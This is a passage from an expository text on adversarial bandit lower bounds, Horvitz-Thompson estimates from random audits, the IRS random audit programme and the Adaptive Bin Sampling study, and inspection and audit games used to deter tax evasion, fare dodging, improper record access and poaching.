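In the proof, one arm is safe, with an average loss of 1/2 − (7/8)·Δ. One of the other K − 1 arms is slightly better, at 1/2 − Δ, and the rest are worse, at 1/2. To find the better arm, the learner must play these K − 1 arms about K/Δ² times in total. The adversary counts these plays and, just before the learner has enough data, moves the advantage to another randomly chosen arm. It can do this S times.

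A learner that searches for the better arm through all S phases loses about S·K/Δ compared with always playing the safe arm. If Δ is about (S/c)·√(K/T), this loss uses up the whole allowance of c·√(KT). If the learner gives up earlier, it stops triggering switches, so the better arm stays where it is for the rest of the run. The learner then loses about Δ·T, or (S/c)·√(KT), compared with a rival who knows where the better arm is in each phase.

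The theorem holds even if the learner is told about every switch as it happens. A perfect change detector would not help, because the hard part is finding the new best arm before it changes again. As with other lower bounds, the constants are very small. With four arms and c = 1, the proof's constants make the bound exceed √(S·K·T) only in runs of about 10¹⁶ rounds or more. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that adaptive opponents cause losses this large in ordinary runs.

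An oblivious adversary must fix the switches before the run starts, so it can't delay a switch until the learner is close to finding the better arm, or leave the arm in place because the learner has stopped searching. A learner that searches at random times can therefore finish some of its searches and benefit from the results until the next switch. This is why AdSwitch and META can achieve a rate of √(S·K·T), up to logarithms, without contradicting the theorem.

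Marinov and Zimmert also explain why one method that works against oblivious adversaries fails against adaptive ones. The method divides the run into long stretches and starts a new copy of EXP3.S in each. A second algorithm, EXP3, chooses each copy's learning rate and receives that copy's average loss as feedback. Against oblivious adversaries, the method's regret is of order √(S·K·T) + T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, even when S is unknown.

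Both algorithms have guarantees against adaptive adversaries when they run alone, but these guarantees assume that the adversary sets each round's losses before it sees the learner's choice in that round. For the upper algorithm, a whole stretch counts as one round. An adaptive adversary can watch the copy's moves during the stretch and change the later losses in response, so the upper algorithm's loss for that round depends on its choice in the same round.

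## Random audits as a check on estimates

Marinov and Zimmert's adversary succeeds because it can time its moves to the learner's search. It can't time them to a random sample that the learner draws after the adversary has moved. A tax office chooses which returns to audit after people have filed them, so random audits can show how much tax people underreported that year even if the office failed to predict it.

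Auditing has a different purpose from exploration. A learner explores to choose better later, so it can ignore an arm that has no chance of becoming the best. An auditor wants to know whether people follow the rules, or whether an estimate still holds, so it must also check cases that nobody would choose for their reward. The ride-hailing company explores when it sends drivers to a neglected district to see what they earn, and audits when it checks randomly chosen trips for overcharging.

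The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses the same random audits to train the model that picks returns for targeted audits and to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Such an estimate requires a known chance of selection for every case. Forced exploration can provide this if it picks arms at random, but UCB can't because its choices aren't random.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimate

Take a population of N cases, where an audit of case i would find an amount yᵢ. The auditor selects case i with a known probability pᵢ, which is greater than zero. If suspicious cases have a higher chance of selection, the plain average of the audited cases is too high. D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson's estimate, published in 1952, corrects this by weighting each audited case by 1/pᵢ:

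μ̂ = (1/N)·Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the audited cases.

An audited case with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 cases.

To prove that the estimate is unbiased, let Iᵢ be 1 if the auditor selects case i and 0 otherwise. The expected value of Iᵢ is pᵢ, so

E[μ̂] = (1/N)·Σ E[Iᵢ]·yᵢ/pᵢ = (1/N)·Σ yᵢ,

where the sums now run over all N cases. The result is the population average. The proof treats the amounts as fixed numbers and assumes nothing about where they came from. They may follow last year's pattern, or people may have changed their behaviour in response to last year's audits. But selecting a case must not change what the audit finds, and the auditor must complete every audit.

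In this made-up example, an auditor divides 10,000 returns into two groups.

| Group | Returns | Chance of audit | Audits | Average adjustment | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | $200 | $1,800,000 |

Estimated unpaid tax is $6.8 million across 10,000 returns, or $680 per return. The plain average of the 190 audits is $2,726, about four times as high. If the low-risk average rises to $600 in the second year, the estimate rises to $1,040 per return. An auditor who uses all 190 audits on the high-risk group collects $950,000 in the first year instead of $518,000, but finds an average of $5,000 in both years and misses the extra $3.6 million of unpaid tax in the low-risk group.

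The estimate is noisy, though. Suppose half of the high-risk returns understate the tax by $10,000, and the share of low-risk returns that understate it by $4,000 increases from one in 20 to three in 20. The standard error is then about $95 before the increase and $143 after it. The $360 rise is about twice the standard error of the difference between the two years, which is moderate evidence of a change. Cases with a low chance of selection can add a lot of noise. A single low-risk audit that finds $50,000 raises the estimate by $500.

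An auditor can pass the yearly estimates to a change detector. Shin and colleagues' e-detector for a rise in the mean suits them because it still works if the auditor changes the selection probabilities every year. But one estimate a year is very little data. If the upper limit on the old mean is $680, the stake is the highest possible and the average run length is at least 20 years, a detector starting from zero would need five yearly estimates of $1,040 to raise an alarm. A detector that uses the individual audits should raise one sooner.

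### The Internal Revenue Service study

The IRS runs two kinds of audit. Its National Research Program divides returns into groups, draws a random sample from each, and examines the sampled returns almost line by line. Operational audits look at specific issues in returns with high risk scores, and the IRS doesn't use them to estimate underreporting or to train its main risk model. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a single yearly batch of audits could both collect revenue and provide an unbiased estimate.

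They treat the task as a bandit problem in which each tax return is an arm and the adjustment after the audit is its reward. The learner can play each arm only once, and new arms arrive every year. It can still learn from past audits because a shared model predicts the adjustment from 500 entries on the return.

The data came from the random programme's audits for 2006 to 2014, which numbered between about 12,800 and 15,600 a year. The researchers treated these returns as the whole population and gave each method a budget of 600 audits a year. They ran every method 20 times, each time on a random 80% of the returns. Results arrived a year late, so decisions for 2008 could use only the audits from 2006. In the first two years, all methods chose returns at random.

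The weights matter when comparing years. The unweighted average adjustment in the sample rose from $2,258 in 2006 to $5,024 in 2014, an increase of 123%. Weighted to represent all taxpayers, the average rose only from $964 to $1,218, or 26%. Much of the difference probably comes from a change in the IRS's sample, in which the share of returns with incomes of $1 million or more rose from 5% in 2006 to 11% in 2014.

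### Adaptive Bin Sampling

Henderson and colleagues' method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), works as follows:

1. Predict the adjustment for every return with a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to past audits.
2. Select the returns with the highest predictions. In the two versions with the best results, these took up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
3. Turn the predictions for the other returns into positive scores that keep the same order. One option is e^(α·r̂), where r̂ is the prediction rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A small α makes the scores nearly equal, and a large α favours risky returns.
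4. Divide these returns into bins with similar scores. Each bin must contain at least as many returns as there are audits left.
5. Give each bin a probability πₕ in proportion to its average score, but no lower than a set minimum.
6. For each of the m remaining audits, draw a bin with these probabilities, then draw one of its unaudited returns at random.
7. Compute the Horvitz-Thompson estimate from the results and retrain the model.

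A bin of Nₕ returns receives m·πₕ audits on average, and all its returns are equally likely to be selected, so each has a selection probability of m·πₕ/Nₕ. This formula would be wrong if a bin could run out of returns, but the minimum bin size prevents that. The returns from step 2 have a selection probability of 1, so each represents only itself.

If a bin of 5,000 returns has the minimum probability of 2.5%, it receives an average of three of the 120 random audits. Each return in the bin has a 0.06% chance of being audited, and each audited return counts as about 1,667 returns. In about one year in 20, the bin receives no audits and the estimate for that year is too low, although it remains unbiased on average.

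Other methods that explore at random don't necessarily provide usable selection probabilities. The researchers tried Thompson sampling on survey data about incomes. This method draws a random value for each case from the model's range of uncertainty and picks the highest. To estimate the selection probabilities, they simulated each year's choice 1,000 times. About three quarters of the estimated probabilities were zero, so a Horvitz-Thompson estimate was impossible.

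### Revenue, bias and scatter

The competing methods were:

- Greedy, which picks the returns with the highest predictions.
- ε-greedy, which picks a share ε of its audits at random and the rest greedily. In the version below, ε is 10%.
- UCB, which adds a bonus to the prediction when the trees in the forest disagree. The second version has a larger bonus.
- Random selection of all 600 returns.

Greedy, ε-greedy and UCB estimate the population average from the model's predictions. A variant called ε-only makes the same choices as ε-greedy but bases its estimate only on the random audits. The table gives bias and scatter as percentages of the true average, where scatter is the standard deviation of the estimate across the 20 runs. A "no-change" audit is one that finds less than $200.

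| Method | Revenue over nine years | Bias | Scatter | No-change audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4 | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| UCB, small bonus | $42.4 million | 15.3 | 9.4 | 38.6% |
| ABS-1 | $41.5 million | 0.4 | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1 | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| ε-only | $41.3 million | 4.3 | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| UCB, large bonus | $40.7 million | 15.6 | 10.2 | 40.7% |
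| ABS-2 | $40.5 million | 0.6 | 24.5 | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5 | 14.7 | 53.1% |

The revenue confidence intervals overlap for every method except random selection, so the ranking of the other methods is uncertain. ABS brought in more than three times as much revenue as random selection, and its estimate had almost no bias. The ε-only estimate is also unbiased in theory, but the researchers attribute its measured bias to the small sample of about 60 random audits a year.

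The paper reports that ABS-1 and ABS-2 reduce variance by 16% and 35% compared with ε-only, but these percentages match the reductions in total error (root mean squared error). The variance, which is the square of the scatter, falls by about 31% and 57%. Part of this advantage comes from ABS having twice as many random audits. With ε at 20%, ε-only also has about 120 random audits, and its scatter is 29.9 and its revenue $38.7 million. ABS-2 still does better on both measures. However, the researchers tried 480 combinations of settings for ABS and only eight for ε-greedy, so ABS had more chances to do well on these data. On the survey data, where they reused the ABS settings without retuning, the bias of ABS was again small, at most 1.3, compared with 13.4 for UCB.

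Greedy selection did surprisingly well on revenue. The researchers suggest that model errors and yearly changes in the mix of returns made it try many kinds of return without deliberate exploration. They warn that this may not be enough in a larger population.

The biased estimates were closer to the truth in a typical year, with a total error of 10.5% for ε-greedy and 21.5% for greedy, compared with 26.8% for ABS-2. But there are good reasons to prefer an unbiased estimate. Averaging nine yearly ABS-2 estimates would reduce the scatter to about 8%, whereas averaging doesn't remove a bias that has the same direction every year. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had audit results for the whole population. In real use, it could grow unnoticed if evasion moved to returns with low predicted risk. Federal guidelines from 2018 also required statistically valid estimates,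 though later guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

ABS would not have been much use for detecting changes at this budget. Its lower scatter, 24.5%, is about as large as the 26% rise in the average adjustment from 2006 to 2014. ABS-2 would need about nine times as many random audits for a rise of that size between two single years to equal two standard errors.

### Income groups

The methods that raised more revenue also tended to audit people with higher incomes. Henderson and colleagues compared greedy selection using the random forest with greedy selection using a simpler model, a rough stand-in for part of the IRS's current system. The random forest raised more revenue, and the people it picked had incomes about $0.2 million to $1 million higher, averaged over the nine years. Both this method and UCB often picked returns with incomes of $1 million or more. The more profitable methods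 also favoured people who reported less than $200,000 of income but had larger receipts from a business or farm.

UCB audited people with even higher incomes than greedy selection did, without raising more revenue. Predictions for high incomes are uncertain partly because adjustments vary so much at those incomes, and further audits don't remove this variation. UCB's bonus doesn't distinguish this variation from uncertainty due to a lack of data, so the method keeps selecting cases that do little to improve its predictions.

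### The random audit programme since 2016

The actual programme is much smaller now than in the years the study covers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, published the sample sizes in *Tax Gap* (2024).

| Tax year | Audits | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Stratified random |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | Stratified random |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed for estimates of improper payments |
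| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | Updated stratified design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half by the new |
| 2020 | 1,500 | New method, random part only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | New method, 1,500 random and 2,500 high-risk |

The new method uses machine learning to score returns. For the first part, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance, then draws at random from each group, so every return has a chance of selection. For the second part, it picks returns likely to need a large adjustment. This division resembles the one in ABS. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating results from their research but would not use any of their models directly.

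Cutting the random sample from 14,200 to 1,500 returns makes an estimate about three times as noisy if the design is otherwise equally efficient. IRS officials told GAO that they expected more uncertainty, especially for particular kinds of income and tax credits. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. The IRS is looking for ways to add data from operational audits to the estimates, which is difficult because it doesn't select those audits at random.

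The IRS stopped using the old method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the new one. According to GAO, by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the models work but had not finished its plan for evaluating the new selection process. Work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold.

Staff cuts have since reduced the agency's capacity for audits of all kinds. The IRS had 17,517 audit and collection employees in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). GAO warned that fewer audits also mean less data for training the agency's models (The Washington Times, 2026).

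### Burden, delay and undetected evasion

Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), the office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, describes them as "guinea pigs" who lose time, pay for representation and may suffer emotionally or in their reputation. At a congressional hearing in 1995 on the programme's predecessor, witnesses argued that these people bore most of the burden of research meant to benefit the whole tax system. Proposals at the hearing included compensating them.

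A useful sample can be small because its precision depends mainly on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the population. About 1,070 random audits are enough to estimate the share of incorrect returns to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, even among 140 million taxpayers. Estimating the average amount owed takes more audits because a few taxpayers owe far more than the rest. Compensating the people audited would also be affordable. Paying 1,500 people $2,000 each would cost $3 million a year, while GAO puts the yearly gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time at $496 billion for 2014 to 2016.

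The delay is harder to fix. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, six years after the last year it covers, because it had to select the returns, complete the audits and check the data. In the two-group example, a rise from $680 to $1,040 per return would cost $21.6 million over six years. Publishing results as each audit ends would be faster, but simple cases probably finish first, so the early results would not be a random sample. Since 2006 the IRS has combined three years of audits in each estimate. This allows smaller samples, but a jump in the last of the three years changes the average by only a third of the jump.

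For more recent years, the IRS publishes projections, such as a tax gap of $688 billion for 2021. These generally assume that people comply at the same rate as in 2014 to 2016, so they can't show whether compliance has changed. GAO's *Tax Fraud*, published in September 2026, used tax year 2022 because it was the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

A prediction model could reduce the noise without adding bias. Let mᵢ be the model's prediction for case i, made before the auditor selects any cases. The estimate

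(1/N)·Σ mᵢ + (1/N)·Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/pᵢ

uses all cases in the first sum and only the audited ones in the second. By the same proof as before, the second sum corrects the model's average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad. If the model is good, the differences yᵢ − mᵢ are smaller than the amounts themselves, and the estimate is less noisy. ABS produces such predictions but doesn't use them in this way. Henderson and colleagues suggest using a model's help in future work.

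None of these estimates corrects for evasion that auditors miss. The IRS makes a separate statistical adjustment for it, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion. In a small trial covering people with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems from those the programme's usual examiners identified. If people switch to methods that examiners tend to miss, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate can fall while evasion rises.

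The study's revenue figures have further weaknesses. They assume that every audit costs the same, and they come from a replay of old data in which each method faced the same returns whatever it had audited before. Taxpayers couldn't react to the audits, so the figures leave out deterrence. If the IRS used ABS every year, people with low risk scores might learn that an audit was unlikely and report less of their income. Each year's estimate would still be unbiased for what auditors can find, because the proof treats the filed returns as given, but the revenue could be quite different.

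## Auditing people who adapt to the audits

How people respond to audits depends on what they gain from breaking a rule and what they lose if an auditor catches them. Game theorists model this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to check and the other decides whether to comply. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the arms control problems of the 1960s and lists later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

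### The audit rate that deters a violation

Suppose a violation gains a person g if nobody catches it and costs F if an auditor does. If auditors check each case with probability p and find every violation in the cases they check, the expected gain is

(1 − p)·g − p·F.

This is zero or less when p is at least g/(g + F). For g = 1 and F = 9, the threshold is 10%.

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, but his formula uses the probability of detection. If auditors find only 60% of the violations in the cases they check, they must audit about 17% of cases to detect 10% of violations.

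The threshold falls to 1% if F rises to 99, and rises to 18% if g is 2 and F stays at 9. A single audit rate therefore deters some people and not others. It also works only if people know roughly what the rate is.

### Why quiet periods end

Suppose 1,000 people each have one case a month, with g = 1 and F = 9. The auditor checks 12% of cases in the month after finding violations and 6% in the month after finding none. People expect last month's audit rate to continue.

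| Month | Audit rate | Rate people expect | Violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 1,000 | 60 |
| 4 | 12% | 6% | 1,000 | 120 |
| 5 | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |

Month 5 is the same as month 1, so the cycle repeats. The auditor checks 9% of cases on average, and half of all cases are violations. A constant rate of 11% would require only slightly more checks and would deter everyone.

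The auditor's estimate of zero violations after month 1 was accurate for a 12% audit rate. The violation rate depends on the audit rate, much as demand can depend on a published forecast, so the auditor could not use that estimate to justify fewer audits.

Even an auditor who reasons carefully has a motive to cut back on checks. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport. To use made-up numbers, suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. A passenger who doesn't pay saves €3 if nobody checks and loses €57 if an inspector does, so not paying saves money on average only if the chance of a check is below 3/60 = 5%. But if everyone paid, checks would bring in no fines and the operator would save money by stopping them.

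In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Here the operator checks 5% of passengers, and 1.50/60 = 2.5% of passengers don't pay. That share of non-payers is just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. A higher fare leads to more checks but doesn't change the share of passengers who don't pay.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors. Avenhaus reports that the actual rate of checks was close to the fare divided by the fine. He suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't truly random. He adds that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how long people travel.

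### Committing to a random policy

The operator could instead announce a rate just above 5% and keep to it. Passengers who understand the policy would then pay the fare. In the example, the operator's net income stays almost unchanged at about €2.92 per passenger, because the extra fares replace the fines. An auditor gains more from such a commitment when violations do harm that fines don't compensate for. The promise is hard to keep because, when the policy works, the checks find nothing month after month.

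A fixed number of inspections can also undermine deterrence. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who can make m inspections in n periods, facing someone who can count the visits. After the last inspection, that person can violate freely. If the penalty is b times the reward for a violation, the inspector's equilibrium strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability

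s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i)·b^(m−i), with i from 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. After each period, the inspector applies the formula again to the periods and inspections that remain. The inspector doesn't need to know whether any violation has gone undetected, because the probabilities don't depend on it.

With one inspection, the formula reduces to 1/(n + b). For ten periods and b = 9, the probability of inspecting starts at 5.3% and rises to 9.1% when two periods remain. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other player complies until the inspection is used. But the inspector has a 47% chance of using it before the last period, which leaves the remaining periods unprotected.

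An inspector who decides independently in each of the ten periods, with a 10% chance of inspecting, also makes one inspection on average. But the chance stays at 10% even after an inspection, which is just enough to deter a violation when b = 9. The inspector needs a flexible budget, though, because there is a 26% chance of two or more inspections.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, let the auditor choose the punishment as well. Their main example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit one of n targets. It commits to audit probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and a fine x between 0 and 1, and the employee then attacks the target with the highest value of

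pᵢ·(aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)·uᵢ,

where aᵢ and uᵢ are what the attack is worth to the employee with and without an audit. A higher fine costs the hospital more even if nobody violates the rules, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

Suppose that reading a celebrity's record is worth 0.6 to an employee and reading a neighbour's record is worth 0.2, but that an audited violation is worth nothing and brings a fine of x. To deter both violations, the audit probabilities must be at least 0.6/(0.6 + x) and 0.2/(0.2 + x). With only one audit, they can't add up to more than 1, so the lowest fine that deters both is √(0.6·0.2), or about 0.35. At that fine, the hospital audits the celebrity's record with probability 63% and the neighbour's with probability 37%.

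For a fixed fine, finding the best probabilities is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Choosing the fine at the same time is harder because the fine multiplies the probabilities, and a simple search can settle on the wrong value. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen error of the optimum in polynomial time.

They also explain why the hospital should commit to a policy. Employees may discover the policy by observation anyway, and their response is easier to predict when they know it. Commitment also gives the hospital a better outcome than any Nash equilibrium. Finally, a sound security mechanism shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. The hospital can publish the probabilities as long as nobody can predict the individual draws.

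Later models are closer to real audit offices. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several auditors, each able to check only some of the targets, and a separate punishment for each target. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has one auditor commit to a strategy against many people with different motives. It notes that computing a leader's best commitment is hard even in games with two followers.

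### Auditing without knowing people's motives

To calculate the threshold, the auditor needs to know what people gain from a violation. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, look for methods that don't require this knowledge. Their example is a police chief who enforces speed limits in a tourist resort. Each cell of the payoff table lists the police's payoff first, then the driver's.

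| | Driver speeds | Driver doesn't speed |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection | 0.19, 0 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Low inspection | 0.2, 1 | 1, 0.8 |

On any given day, low inspection gives the police a higher payoff whatever the driver does. A learner with low ordinary regret therefore chooses it almost always, just as it would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Drivers who notice this will speed, and the police then get a payoff of 0.2 a day.

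If the police commit to high inspection on a random 20% of days, speeding gives the driver an average payoff of 0.8, the same as not speeding. If the driver breaks this tie by obeying the limit, the police get an average payoff of 0.94. In practice, the police would choose a slightly higher rate so that they don't have to rely on how the driver breaks the tie.

But tourists won't know the policy when they arrive and can only learn from what they see during their stay. Blocki and colleagues model this as a bounded-memory game, in which payoffs can depend on the current actions and the outcomes of the last m rounds. An outcome is a signal that both players observe, such as the number of police cars by the road.

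A *k-adaptive* adversary reacts to at most k recent outcomes and starts afresh at regular intervals, as when one tourist leaves and another arrives. The k-adaptive regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, counting how the adversary would have reacted to that strategy within each interval. Ordinary regret is the case k = 0. With unlimited k, the measure counts reactions to the whole history, as policy regret does.

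Suppose all tourists stay for the same seven days and speed from the second day on unless they have seen high inspection. The police can use high inspection on arrival day and low inspection for the rest of the week. The police then average 0.96 a day if tourists obey the limit on the first day and 0.88 if they speed. With low inspection all week, the police would average 0.31 and 0.20. The schedule works only because tourists don't know it, whereas a resident would soon learn to speed on the other six days.

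To find such a strategy without knowing the driver's payoffs, the police can run EXP3 on a list of candidate strategies and keep each choice for a block of days. This resembles Arora and colleagues' block method. For J strategies, Blocki and colleagues bound the average regret per round by

(m + 4·√(J·log J))/T^(1/4).

This bound shrinks very slowly. If the police remember seven days and consider eight strategies (high inspection on one particular weekday, or never), it falls below 1 only after about 800 years. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing before then. A better block length would shorten this to decades. The algorithm could also do well much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

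Computation is another obstacle. If each day has two possible outcomes, seven days have 128 possible histories. A fixed strategy assigns an action to every history, so there are 2¹²⁸ fixed strategies. The table shows what is possible when the learner must compete with all of them.

| Adversary's reactions that count | Learner sees the adversary's actions | Learner sees only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
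| None (k = 0) | Efficient approximation | Exact method hard, efficient approximation |
| Within each interval (k ≥ 1) | Possible, but hard | Possible, but hard |
| All (k unlimited) | Impossible | Impossible |

"Hard" means that no algorithm can make the average regret approach zero in time polynomial in the number of histories, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. An approximation brings the average regret down to a small constant instead of zero. It is an open question whether an efficient approximation exists for k ≥ 1.

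The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set many variables to true or false so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible. In the game, each history stands for a variable, and the learner's action after that history sets its value. The learner gets a reward only if its choices satisfy a randomly drawn condition. Matching the best fixed strategy would therefore mean solving the puzzle, for which even good approximations are hard to find. The impossibility proof uses a game in which one missed opportunity can lower the payoff forever.

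These limits matter less if the auditor considers only a few simple policies. An auditor who doesn't know people's motives could choose among several random audit rates and keep each one long enough for people to notice it.

### Evidence on how people respond

A Danish experiment provides strong evidence that audits change behaviour. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses the experiment, which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters both increased the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected the income that third parties, such as employers, report to the authority.

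The inspection game can explain this difference. If an employer has reported a salary, the authority can detect a false figure without an audit. The probability of detection is already far above the threshold, so the threat of an audit changes little. For self-reported income, detection depends much more on audits. The authority chose people at random, so other differences between the groups probably don't explain the result. But the experiment measured responses in the year after the audits, so it doesn't show what happens when people watch the audit rate fall over many years.

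There is less evidence on adaptation by poachers. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) presents LIZARD, a bandit algorithm for planning ranger patrols. It divides a park into squares of one square kilometre and decides how much effort to spend in each. The reward is the number of squares where rangers detect poaching. LIZARD gives each combination of square and effort a UCB score, but lowers the score if results from similar squares show that it is too high. It also assumes that more effort never reduces detections. Using this assumption and the results from similar squares, it can learn about many squares from few patrols.

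LIZARD also uses old patrol records in its averages, but it leaves the old visits out when it calculates the bonuses. Rangers tend to have visited the good squares often, so standard UCB, which would count those visits, would give the good squares tiny bonuses and spend a long time on bad squares with no records.

The researchers tested LIZARD in a simulator based on patrol data from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Each method started with 50 days of records and planned patrols for 500 days. The scores in the table are averages over 30 runs, where 0 is the result of a fixed plan based on the old records and 100 is the best possible result. CUCB learns about each square separately, Zooming treats each complete patrol plan as a single option, and MINION is an earlier method for planning patrols.

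| Method | 25 squares, 1 team | 25 squares, 5 teams | 100 squares, 5 teams | 100 squares, 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIZARD | 93.1 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| CUCB | 57.1 | 68.3 | 50.9 | 49.4 |
| Zooming | −5.5 | 40.8 | −36.0 | −22.7 |
| MINION | −39.3 | −10.1 | −14.4 | −13.7 |

LIZARD learned quickly, but the simulated poachers didn't react to the patrols, so the simulations didn't test deterrence. Rewarding detections could even weaken deterrence in the field. If patrols scare poachers away from a square, detections there fall and LIZARD sends the rangers elsewhere. The poachers can then come back, as the violators did in the monthly cycle. Xu and colleagues argue that poachers couldn't predict the patrols without access to the patrol data. But poachers may not need to predict them if they can see where rangers have stopped going.

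Xu and colleagues first planned patrols purely to gather information. Conservation experts told them rangers couldn't spare the time, so each patrol had to help stop poaching as well.

### One audit rate for several purposes

The same random audits can deter violations, measure how common they are and detect changes. The auditor therefore needs the highest of the three audit rates these purposes require, not their sum.

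Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a week and violations become more common in a class that makes up 2% of them. If the office audits a random 10% of all cases, it checks 100 a week, including about two of the 20 in the affected class. If the detector needs 20 observations from that class, the alarm comes after ten weeks on average. In general, the delay in weeks is

n/(p·c·M),

where n is the number of observations needed, p the audit rate, c the class's share of all cases and M the number of cases a week.

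The table compares three audit rates. The standard error is for the share of violations in the class over a year, assuming the true share is 20%. The last column gives the largest gain g that the audits deter when F = 9.

| Audit rate | Audits a week | Average delay | Standard error | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 weeks | 5.5 points | 0.47 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 weeks | 3.9 points | 1 |
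| 25% | 250 | 4 weeks | 2.5 points | 3 |

With a heavy penalty, a low audit rate can deter people but still provide data too slowly. If F were 99, auditing 1% of cases would deter anyone with a gain of 1, but the office would need about 100 weeks to collect 20 observations from the class.

Even with a 10% audit rate, about 200 cases from the class pass through the office before the alarm, and about 180 of them are not audited. Twenty observations are enough to detect only a large change, such as the earlier rise from 40% to 80%. If violations rise from 2% to 10%, Lorden's formula gives about 82 observations, or 41 weeks, for the same average run length of 1,000. People who know the threshold can stay below it or stop before the alarm, so the alarm limits undetected harm but doesn't eliminate it.

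If the office can recognise the class before an audit, it can cut the delay to four weeks by auditing 25% of that class and 10% of all other cases, which takes 103 audits a week. Horvitz-Thompson weights correct the overall estimate for the unequal rates. If only an audit can show which class a case belongs to, the office must raise the rate for every case, which takes 250 audits a week.

Either way, the office should draw the cases to audit only after people have acted. It can also audit suspicious cases, but those audits shouldn't replace the random minimum. A long run without violations doesn't justify lowering that minimum, because the audits may be deterring violations. To test whether fewer audits would be enough, the office could announce a lower audit rate to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's violation rate with everyone else's.
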